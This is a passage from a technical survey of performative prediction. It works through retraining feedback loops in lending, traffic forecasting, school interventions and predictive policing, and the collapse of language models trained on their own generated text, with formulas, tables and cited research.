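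By the same calculation, any single update longer than 2Lε/γ lowers the deployed loss, because the gain from fitting exceeds any harm from the shift. Shorter updates are not guaranteed to lower it, and a retraining process that converges eventually makes only shorter updates.

In the first coin example, ε = 0.2, L = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083. The bound is useful here because θ can range from 0 to 0.5. For the traders, suppose z₀ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the lender considers forecasts from 0 to 2. Then L = 3.5, ε = 0.5 and γ = 1, so the bound is 3.5, which is wider than the whole range of forecasts and rules nothing out. If z₀ followed a bell curve, profits could be arbitrarily extreme and L would be infinite.

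Two policies with similar parameters can also have very different losses. The bound limits the distance between their parameters, and multiplying it by the steepness of the deployed loss gives a limit on the difference in loss. For applicants who adjust their features to suit the policy, Perdomo and colleagues obtain a limit of 2Lε(K + Lε)/γ, where K is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters. When K or L is large, this limit can be large even if the parameters are close. A slightly higher loss per case also adds up for an operator that scores millions of people.

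The bound also requires a finite ε, which many decision rules do not allow. If a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in the parameters can move a whole group of similar patients across it and abruptly change their outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a policy's influence "patently false in practice". Their method drops these restrictions and finds a stable random mixture of policies using few deployments. But it still aims for stability, so it does not bound how much the operator loses by ignoring the shift term.

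### How bad can a stable policy be?

For any curvature γ and any gap, Miller and colleagues construct a problem whose only stable policy has the highest deployed loss of any policy, exceeding the optimal loss by at least that gap. One can read their construction as an investment problem. A lender invests an amount θ, between 0 and 4, in a district. Each unit returns z, so the lender's profit after costs is θz − ½θ². The loss is the negative of this profit. Investment supports local trade, so the return rises with investment according to z = 0.75θ. The profit after deployment is then 0.25θ², which reaches its maximum of 4 at θ = 4.

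At θ = 4, the lender records a return of 3. If the return stayed at 3, an investment of 3 would earn 4.5, so the refit recommends cutting the investment to 3. After the cut, the return and the profit both fall to 2.25. The next refit recommends investing 2.25, which earns 1.27. Each refit finds the best investment for the return it was given, but repeated retraining moves θ towards 0, where the lender invests and earns nothing. If the upper limit on θ were 40 instead of 4, the stable policy would earn 400 less than the optimal one.

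The feedback in this example is too weak to stop retraining from converging. Let β be the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Retraining is guaranteed to converge when ε is below γ/β, but in this construction the stable policy is the worst one whenever ε is above γ/(2β). With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the investment problem lies between the two thresholds, as does the second coin example, with ε = 0.8. The stable policy can still be optimal in that range, as it would be in the traders example if loans changed only the average profit and the feedback strength were 0.75.

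Below the lower threshold, a stable policy can still have a high loss. Miller and colleagues consider an outcome with a fixed mean m and a standard deviation of εθ, so that the policy affects only the variance. Refitting gives m after one round, for any ε, while the optimal policy is m/(1 + ε²). With m = 10 and ε = 0.5, the stable policy is 10, with a loss of 12.5, and the optimal policy is 8, with a loss of 10. Multiplying m by ten multiplies the difference in loss by a hundred, from 2.5 to 250, though the stable policy's loss remains 25% higher than the optimal policy's.

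In another of their examples, every policy is stable. The policy forecasts an outcome as θx, and the outcome then follows an exponential distribution with mean θx. Every forecast is right on average, so refitting never changes θ, but the deployed loss grows with θ². An operator could test the policy for stability every year and find it stable each time, without any evidence that a smaller θ would do better. The loss is lowest at θ = 0, where every outcome is zero and therefore perfectly predictable. If x were the size of a shop and the outcome its sales, the policy with the lowest loss would leave the shop with no sales.

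These problems are constructed, and there is less evidence from realistic data. Miller and colleagues ran a credit-scoring simulation in which applicants adjusted their features to look safer. Even at a sensitivity of 0.0001, two methods that take the shift into account reached significantly higher accuracy than two forms of retraining. Part of that difference may come from slow fitting, since such a small shift should hardly matter unless the loss is nearly flat. At a sensitivity of 100, retraining quickly converged to a poor policy and barely improved after about 10,000 samples.

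An operator with more power to move the data can lose more by ignoring that power. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define this power, P, as the average distance by which the operator's most influential available policy would move people's data. They prove that a policy fitted to data from any earlier deployment has a deployed loss at most 4LP above the optimum. A small lender whose applicants can easily go elsewhere has little power, so it loses little by ignoring its own influence.

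Even in a market of small lenders, the loss at a stable policy can be much higher than the loss at the optimal one. Hardt and colleagues study firms that share the same loss and divide the population evenly. Suppose all the firms use the same policy and none would gain by changing it alone. As the number of firms grows, that policy approaches one that would be stable for a monopolist. If the firms colluded, they would instead choose the monopolist's optimal policy, but no single lender in the competitive market can do much to close the gap in loss between the two.

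## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it cycle or diverge?

In the examples so far, retraining has ended at a stable policy, though sometimes a poor one. Successive refits can also swing back and forth indefinitely, or move further from the stable policy each time. The outcome depends on how strongly the policy affects the data and how sharply the loss function curves.

### The convergence theorem

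Perdomo and colleagues compare the two using the sensitivity ε and the constants β and γ from the previous section. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data, and the strong convexity γ is the least it changes per unit change in the parameters.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable policy θ*, and retraining approaches it from any starting point θ₀:

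‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

The proof compares the refits of two policies. If the policies are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart. At the first policy's refit, the average loss on that policy's data has zero slope. Replacing those data with the second policy's data changes the slope at that point by at most βεd. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so it returns to zero within βεd/γ of that point, at the second policy's refit. The two refits are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the two policies were. When εβ/γ is below 1, refitting shrinks every distance by at least that factor, so it has exactly one fixed point, which is the stable policy. Refitting leaves the stable policy unchanged, so each round multiplies any other policy's distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

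Convergence is fast unless the factor is close to 1. Cutting the distance a thousandfold takes 10 refits when the factor is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. The last is too slow to help a lender that refits once a year. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) construct a problem in which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees, so a better proof would not improve these figures in general.

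The condition is sufficient, but retraining can converge without it, as in the earlier example of a policy that affects only the variance. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender scoring 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, who could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. They tested full refits and a method that needs less computation because it takes only one small step towards lower loss each round. Both converged at low sensitivities and failed to converge at high ones. The single-step method has its own, stricter condition, which none of the tested sensitivities met, so the theory did not cover the cases where that method converged.

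### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Traffic forecasts are a common example of self-negating prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how drivers switch to a route when a service predicts that it will be quiet, and so make it busy. Suppose a navigation app forecasts how many thousand cars will cross a bridge each hour. When it forecasts θ, the average count is 2.2 − 1.2θ. The feedback strength μ is −1.2, and the only stable forecast is 1, because when the app forecasts 1,000 cars, 1,000 cross on average.

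As in the traders example, the loss is ½(θ − z)² and each refit sets the forecast to the average outcome under the previous one, but here the forecast does not affect the spread. If an app's first forecast is 1.10, the average outcome is 0.88, which becomes the next forecast. The lower forecast attracts drivers and the average rises to 1.144, so the next refit sets the forecast to 1.144.

For comparison, suppose a video platform forecasts average viewing time and places videos with high forecasts more prominently, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. Let the average be 1.2θ − 0.2 minutes, so that μ is +1.2 and the stable forecast is again 1. The table gives each forecast's excess deployed loss, which is its deployed loss minus that of the stable forecast.

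| Refits so far | Traffic forecast (μ = −1.2) | Excess deployed loss | Viewing forecast (μ = +1.2) | Excess deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 0.0242 | 1.100 | 0.00020 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.0348 | 1.120 | 0.00029 |
| 2 | 1.144 | 0.0502 | 1.144 | 0.00041 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.0723 | 1.173 | 0.00060 |

In both cases, each refit has no excess loss on the data it was fitted to, but the excess deployed loss grows by 44% per round. Leaving the first traffic forecast in place would keep the excess deployed loss at 0.0242. The stable forecast is also optimal here, so the harm comes entirely from moving away from it.

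With this loss, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable policy by μ, as Hardt shows for a wider class of models. The excess deployed loss is ½(1 − μ)²(θ − θ*)², so each round multiplies it by μ², which is 1.44 in both examples. Successive refits alternate between sides of the stable policy when μ is negative and stay on one side when it is positive, in which case a viewing forecast that started at 0.90 would drift downwards. For this loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is |μ|, so the theorem's condition is the same for both kinds of feedback.

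The sign of μ makes a large difference to the loss an operator sees. At the same distance from the stable policy, the traffic forecast has 121 times the excess loss of the viewing forecast. Viewing time rises with the forecast, so the forecast stays nearly correct while the platform's recommendations and its viewers' habits drift away from where they began. At exactly μ = 1, an operator could not detect the drift from the loss. For example, if the average were θ + 0.1, there would be no stable forecast, and every refit would raise the forecast by 0.1 without changing the deployed loss.

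Real-world quantities have limits, which can turn divergence into a cycle. The number of cars cannot fall below zero, and from the thirteenth refit onwards the traffic forecast alternates between 0 and 2,200 cars. When the app forecasts no cars, 2,200 arrive, and when it forecasts 2,200, none do. The excess deployed loss is then 2.42 every round, a hundred times its initial value.

Drivers who ignore the app can prevent this. Lee and Zrnic prove that if a share α of the data does not depend on the policy, the factor in the convergence theorem falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the traffic example, the factor drops below 1 once more than a sixth of the traffic ignores the forecast. If a quarter ignores it, the factor is 0.9, and the forecasts run 1.10, 0.91, 1.081, 0.927 and so on, approaching 1 if the unaffected traffic averages 1. But if the unaffected traffic changes over time, the stable forecast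 moves with it, and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic also bound how much the total loss exceeds that of the stable policies. The bound is proportional to how far the stable policy moves, divided by 1 minus the factor, so a factor of 0.9 makes it ten times what it would be without feedback.

Feedback can also differ between people. In Hardt's model, the predictions for each kind of case change separately, so a single model can settle for one group while its predictions for another swing ever more widely. If the environment itself repeats, as traffic does with the seasons, and the feedback is weak enough, retraining converges to a repeating sequence of policies, so a cycle does not always mean that retraining has failed.

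Mixing in older data can help a self-negating loop settle. Suppose the app fits each forecast to equal parts of the last two rounds' data. Starting from 1.10 and 0.88, it would then forecast 1.012, 1.065, 0.954 and 0.989, and settle at 1. With the same change, the viewing forecast would drift more slowly but still without end. Khorsandi and colleagues prove a more general result using a different measure of sensitivity, based on changes in the predictions rather than the parameters. In that setting, retraining on only the latest data is guaranteed to converge up to a factor of 1, and averaging the last two datasets extends the limit to about 1.155.

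Some retraining loops neither settle nor repeat. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study forecasters who all predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do with a price, when every forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. Each round, the forecasters adjust their models by a limited step instead of refitting them fully. If the steps are small enough, they converge to the stable policy, which in this model is also optimal. But for any fixed step size, enough combined influence makes the process chaotic in some problems. There are then infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. A single forecaster with enough influence can cause this, and so can many forecasters with little influence each.

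### Loss functions without enough curvature

The theorem's guarantee also fails if the loss does not curve, however weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the loss yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If y is positive, retraining picks −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next retraining picks 1, and the policy keeps alternating between the two. The only stable policy is 0, and retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

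With ε = 0.01, each refit has a loss of −0.01 before deployment and +0.01 after it, compared with 0 for the stable policy. The harm to the operator is therefore small when the feedback is weak. People subject to the policy may not consider the harm small, since the policy reverses completely every round.

A sharp corner in the loss can have the same effect. In another example, the loss has plenty of curvature, but its slope jumps at one point, so no finite β exists. Retraining then alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), and the swing gets larger as the feedback gets weaker.

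### Decisions made by threshold

The theorem also fails in a third case, when a small change in the policy can cause an abrupt change in the data. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the policy θ is between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Repeated retraining makes θ alternate between 1 and 0. Each refit has a loss of 0 on the data used to train it and a loss of 1, the worst possible, after deployment, while keeping θ at ½ would give a loss of 0.25. No stable policy exists in this example because the outcome lacks the continuity that Grunberg and Modigliani's argument requires.

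Operators create such jumps whenever they act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. It cites Wisconsin data in which the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, with students below it more likely to graduate.

Suppose a school helps a group of similar students whenever their predicted graduation rate is below 60%, and this help raises their actual rate from 55% to 75%. If the model predicts 55%, the school helps them and 75% graduate. The refit model then predicts 75%, so the school withdraws the help and the rate falls back to 55%. The next refit predicts 55%, the school restores the help, and the cycle repeats.

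| Prediction in use | Help | Graduation rate | Deployed loss | Loss of the next refit before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes | 75% | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |
| 75% | No | 55% | 0.2875 | 0.2475 |

Every prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and every refit appears to correct the error. If the school had kept its first prediction, the loss would have stayed at 0.2275 and the students would have kept getting help. A prediction just under 60% would lower the loss to about 0.21, because its error is smaller and it still triggers the help.

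The sensitivity ε has no finite value in this example. Predictions of 59.9% and 60.1% differ by 0.002, but the graduation rates they produce differ by 0.20, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the two predictions approach the cutoff from opposite sides. The problem is less severe when students' predictions are spread out, because a small change in the parameters then moves only a few of them across the cutoff and the overall data change gradually. But ε can still be large if many predictions lie close to the cutoff or the help is very effective.

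### The error floor with limited data

With enough curvature and weak, smooth feedback, retraining converges if it has unlimited data. A real operator refits on a finite sample, and the sampling error in one policy affects the data for the next. Kabra and Patel give an exact formula for the case in which the policy shifts only the mean. There are d quantities to forecast, each with variance σ₀², and their means are μ₀ + μθ. If the operator starts at θ = 0 and uses N fresh records in each round, the expected squared distance from the stable policy after T rounds is

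E‖θ_T − θ*‖² = ‖μ₀‖² μ²ᵀ/(1 − μ)² + (dσ₀²/N) × (1 − μ²ᵀ)/(1 − μ²).

The first term comes from the starting point and fades when μ is between −1 and 1. Under the same condition, the second grows each round towards a limit of dσ₀²/(N(1 − μ²)). Each refit adds a new sampling error with variance dσ₀²/N, and the feedback multiplies the old error by μ. The variances therefore add up to dσ₀²/N times the series 1 + μ² + μ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − μ²). More rounds of retraining cannot lower this limit, but ten times as many records per round would cut it to a tenth.

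The floor for the policy is the same whether feedback is self-fulfilling or self-negating, but the effect on the deployed loss is not. Multiplying the floor by ½(1 − μ)² gives an expected excess deployed loss of (dσ₀²/2N) × (1 − μ)/(1 + μ). With one quantity to forecast, a variance of 1 and 100 records per round, the long-run values are:

| Feedback strength μ | Squared distance from stable policy | Excess deployed loss |
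|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| −0.5 | 0.013 | 0.0150 |
| −0.9 | 0.053 | 0.0950 |

Sampling noise adds 19 times as much loss under strong self-negating feedback as it does with no feedback. Under self-fulfilling feedback it adds almost none, because outcomes move towards the noisy forecast. The policy still moves as far from the stable one as it does under self-negating feedback of the same strength.

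Kabra and Patel also show that the error vanishes over time if the sample grows from round to round, even if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The known guarantees for general problems require much more data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets within a distance δ of the stable policy if εβ/γ is below ½, but the required sample size grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus the outcome. With ten features, halving δ multiplies the required sample size by about 2,000.

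### Finding a stable policy under strong feedback

When retraining diverges, a stable policy may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one does for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded range. An operator could look for it without retraining. This is easy for the traffic forecast, because Hardt's calculation gives the feedback strength from two successive refits. The forecasts were 1.10, 0.88 and 1.144, so they changed by −0.22 and then by +0.264, a ratio of −1.2. The operator can calculate the stable forecast of 1 from this ratio and the forecasts, even though retraining was moving away from it.

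Finding a stable policy can be intractable when there are many parameters and feedback is less orderly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable policy is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which researchers know no efficient general method. Its hardest members, the PPAD-complete problems, include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An efficient method for finding stable policies would therefore also yield one for finding Nash equilibria, which most researchers think is unlikely to exist.

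The margin depends on how precise the answer must be. If the operator will accept an error of δ in the stability condition, the problem is hard for values of εβ/γ up to about 1 + 68δ, which is 1.068 when δ = 0.001. This holds even for squared-error loss and a mean outcome that changes linearly with the policy. Without limits on the parameters, such a problem would usually reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Confining each parameter to a range makes it hard, because the operator must then work out which parameters are at their limits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

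Anagnostides and colleagues prove a second result that does not depend on any assumption about Nash equilibria. If a method learns about the world only by deploying a policy and seeing what the refit would be, the number of refits it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. No such method is therefore efficient on every problem with strong feedback, though a particular lender's problem may have enough structure to be easy, as the traffic forecast does.

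Some efficient methods still work slightly above 1, where the convergence theorem no longer applies. Anagnostides and colleagues give one that allows the value to exceed 1 by an amount proportional to the fourth power of the accepted error. At exactly 1, plain retraining can alternate forever, but Farina and Perdomo show that their method for finding random mixtures of policies also yields a single stable policy, because the average of the mixture is stable. Above 1, the average may not be stable, and the operator may have to keep choosing among several policies at random.

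## What happens when the policy selects or generates its own training data?

The traffic forecast and the school's cutoff changed the data by changing what people did. A policy can also change the data without changing anyone's behavior, because its decisions determine which outcomes the operator can record. A language model can generate part of the data itself, when its output ends up in its successor's training text.

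### Kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and classifies the feedback loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies or takes part | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that often misunderstands them |
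| Individual | People's actual characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of those characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills of only the people it hires |
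| Adversarial | Characteristics or measurements, through people's strategic reactions | An applicant opens extra credit lines to look safer |

Lending can have all of these loops at once. The coin, trader and traffic examples were outcome loops. A model loop exists only if the decision affects which cases the operator can learn from, so a lender that saw every applicant's outcome would not have one.

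### Rejected applicants leave no repayment record

In a model loop, retraining corrects some mistakes and preserves others. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications a year, 60 from type A applicants, who repay 90% of the time, and 40 from type B applicants, who repay 80% of the time. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 3, so lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%. Each January, the lender sets its predicted repayment rate for each type to the actual rate on that type's loans from the past year. It then lends to any type whose predicted rate is at least 75%.

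With 40 loans to type B, there is a 16% chance that 11 or more default through bad luck. The predicted repayment rate then drops below 75%, and the lender stops lending to type B. The next year's records contain no type B loans, so the lender has no evidence against its low prediction and keeps it. Over ten refits, the chance that type B loses access for good is 83%. If the lender instead overestimates a type's repayment rate, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and lowers its prediction, so only mistaken rejections accumulate.

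| Average result | Lending to A and B | Lending to A only |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate on loans made | 14% | 10% |
| Loss per loan made | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Loss per applicant, including missed borrowers | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The last row adds a loss of 1 for every rejected applicant who would have repaid. The lender can calculate only the first two rows, and both make the mistaken rejection look like an improvement. Total profit doesn't reveal the mistake either. The type B loans lost at least 4 in the unlucky year, so dropping them seems to raise profit, although they earn 8 in an average year.

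*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data from a lender of small loans in Spain that had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the borrowers the lender had selected. This gap is plausible at acceptance rates of 20% to 40%, which Kozodoi and colleagues give as the lender's historical range, but the acceptance rate in the dataset is too high to explain it. The lender had accepted more than two-thirds of the applications in the dataset, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been 58%.

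They also simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 rounds on the applicants it had accepted. Tests on accepted applicants estimated that the model would choose loans with a bad rate of 1.4%, but the rate was 21% when it chose from the full range of applicants. The model improved with retraining as records accumulated, but its bad rate was on average 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Their method of guessing outcomes for some rejected applicants removed only about a quarter of this difference.

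Selection does not always bias the fitted model. If the lender decides using only the features in its records, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features would repay at the same rate. The lender can then use the accepted applicants to estimate how the rejected ones would have repaid, provided it accepts some applicants of each type. It has no repayment data for types it never accepts, such as type B. The estimates are also unreliable when staff overrule the model using information the model lacks, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

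Random variation can give a policy data about people it would usually exclude. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that learned whether users liked an item only if it had recommended the item to them. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the group more interested in the item but stayed poor much longer for the other group. Predictions for that second group eventually improved because random variation put a few of its members above the recommendation cutoff. A lender can produce the same effect deliberately by approving a few applications at random.

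### Patrols find crime where they go

Police records have a similar gap, because officers discover crimes in the places they patrol. Researchers have modelled the resulting feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for a north district and blue for a south district. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. The patrol finds a crime with probability equal to the district's crime rate. If it finds one, the department adds another ball of that colour.

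Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. An early discovery in the north makes patrols there more likely, and those patrols lead to more discoveries. The share of patrols going north eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In one run out of five, one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

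If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets nearly every patrol. Let a and b be the crime rates in the north and south, and let p be the share of patrols going north. The north's share of new records is then

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)),

which is greater than p whenever a is greater than b. New records therefore keep raising the north's share, even if it has only slightly more crime.

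This takes a very long time when the rates are close. Starting from ten records for each district, a north district with twice the crime rate receives 90% of patrols after about 900 records, ignoring random variation. With a crime rate only 10% higher, it would need more than 300 billion records. So when districts have nearly equal crime rates, any rapid concentration of patrols in the urn model comes from early luck. A department that always patrols the district with the most records would concentrate its patrols much faster, because a lead of one record would send every patrol there.

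The forecast can look increasingly accurate as this happens. Suppose the north and south have equal crime rates, but 90% of patrols go north. A forecast that the next recorded crime has a 90% chance of being in the north is correct on average, with a squared-error loss of 0.09. With evenly divided patrols, the best forecast would have a loss of 0.25. But half of all crimes still happen in the south, so the 90% forecast has a loss of 0.41 when measured on all crimes.

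Reports from residents reduce the problem because they do not depend on patrols. Suppose the north has 55% of the crime and residents of both districts are equally likely to report it. Then 74% of patrols end up going north if reports make up about a sixth of the records, and 57% if they make up two-thirds.

To correct for this feedback in discovered crimes, the department can draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. When 90% of the balls are red, the department keeps 10% of its discoveries in the north and 90% of those in the south. This cancels the effect of the uneven patrols, so new records arrive in the ratio a to b and patrol shares approach the districts' true shares of crime. The correction changes only the input, so a department could use it with software it cannot modify. But it discards most discoveries when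 patrols are very uneven, and it assumes officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime in either district.

### How rare cases vanish from generated text

A language model trained on its predecessor's output can lose a rare fact much as the lender lost type B. Suppose each generation trains on 10,000 sentences and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The first generation trains on human text, and each later one trains on text sampled from the model before it. A fact that occurs in one human sentence in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the model gives it zero probability, so no later generation can recover it. The chance of losing the fact rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Facts that survive become more common, so the average frequency stays the same.

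Common cases last much longer. If diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen sentences differ, it takes about 6,900 generations to halve. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early model collapse, where rare cases disappear, from late model collapse, where the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They prove that in a setting like this one, sampling error alone eventually leaves a single case. Real models also make errors because they are too simple for the data or are trained imperfectly, and these errors can add text no human would have written.

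The main experiment started with OPT-125m, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Each later generation was trained on text generated by the one before. Over the generations, the output shifted towards sentences that the first model was likely to produce, but it also included more sentences that the first model would almost never produce. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

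Less varied text is easier to predict. A developer who tests each generation only on its predecessor's output could therefore see that loss fall while the loss on human text rises. Shumailov and colleagues tested on human text and found that performance got worse when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it in each generation.

### What counts as collapse?

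Researchers disagree about how serious these results are, partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in loss on real data, unlimited growth in that loss, and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while a later group said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

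The definitions can also conflict within a single paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, the loss measure on human text rose, then fell back and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. The model clearly deteriorated, but the loss did not grow without limit.

Even for a simple bell curve, the result depends on how collapse is defined. If each generation fits a mean and variance to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Yet the distance from the original distribution, averaged over possible runs, grows without limit, because in a few runs the variance becomes very large and the mean moves far from its original value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers of large language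 models cannot feasibly repeat the whole process and average the results.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The most dramatic results come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with keeping the original data and every later batch. For linear regression, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already derived the error when new data replaces old, and noted that it still grows, though more slowly, if each synthetic dataset is larger than the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the error when all data is kept. The table scales errors so that the first model, which trains on real data, has an error of 1.

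| Generation | Replace all data | Replace with ever larger synthetic datasets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Under replacement, each generation adds new noise to the errors it inherits. If the developer keeps everything, batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never total more than π²/6, or about 1.64. In the third column, each generation trains on as much data as in the last column, but all of it comes from the latest model. The error still grows without limit, so having more data isn't enough without keeping the earlier data.

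Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. The loss rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they kept all the data. For generated faces, however, keeping all the data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and the faces lost rarer details such as glasses.

A bounded error can also be much larger than the error from training on the same amount of real data. In the regression example, ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its initial value, whereas one real batch and nine synthetic ones raise it to 1.55 times the initial value. This missed improvement is closer to the concern behind "strong model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes that result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further gains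 from additional training data. A model can therefore stop benefiting from more data without getting worse from one generation to the next.

Keeping all the data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under certain conditions for models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. The paper also constructs cases where collapse is arbitrarily fast even though the developer keeps all the data. It describes these cases as artificial, since they rely on models whose output changes drastically after a tiny change in the parameters.

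### How much real text is enough?

Hardt asks whether continued training can remove the influence of a flawed starting model. Let P* be the distribution of real text, Pₜ the model after t rounds, and λₜ the synthetic share of the next training set, with the rest being fresh real text. With unlimited data and an exact fit, the new model matches the mixture, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λₜ(Pₜ − P*).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by the synthetic share. With 10% real text in every round, the starting model's influence falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The influence still disappears if the real share shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the influence remains permanently.

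With no real text, λₜ is 1 and the model never changes. This doesn't contradict the collapse results, because Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which removes rare facts. To see how sampling error adds up, suppose each model only estimates an average, and all the training sets are the same size. The synthetic share λ then plays the same role as the feedback strength in the earlier formula for the error floor, and the long-run squared error is 1/(1 − λ²) times that of a single fit to real data. The error stays finite with any fixed, nonzero share of real text, but it is about 5 times that of the single fit with 10% real text and about 50 times with 1%.

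This may help reconcile Hardt's result with two seemingly less optimistic papers. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't prevent collapse, though enough human data can. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that a high enough ratio of real data is critical for stability.

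In Hardt's setting, keeping old data protects a good starting dataset from accumulating noise, but it also preserves the errors of a bad one. Suppose a developer starts with a pool of text, adds a batch of the same size as that initial pool each round, and never deletes anything. Each batch contains 10% real text. After 22 rounds, about 76% of the starting model's influence remains, compared with 10% if the developer discards the old pool each round. If the developer keeps everything, that influence would take more than 10 billion rounds to fall to 10%. The choice between keeping and discarding old data depends on whether the developer trusts the original data more than the new text.

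The source of synthetic text matters as well as its quantity. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another's output. In these networks, whether a model collapses depends on whether errors can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model without stable data sources. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can remain stable if the model producing that text learns only from stable sources. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that repeated learning can preserve structure in simple networks trained on one another's output, but the theory still needs to be extended to nonlinear networks.

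For models trained on web text, the synthetic share also depends on which sites the developer collects. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that about four-fifths of the increase in pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text comes from poorly connected sites at the edge of the web. Pages on the most central sites are the least likely to be fully AI-generated or to contain AI-edited text. A developer could lower the synthetic share by favouring central sites, but this might exclude rare human-written material that appears only at the edge.

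## What happens when people change their behaviour in response to the policy?

When people respond to a policy, records can mislead because they describe behaviour under the previous version. This can happen even when the records are complete, unlike those of a lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. For example, clinicians treat the patients a model flags, loan applicants change the features that affect their score, and workers train for a job only if they expect it to pay.

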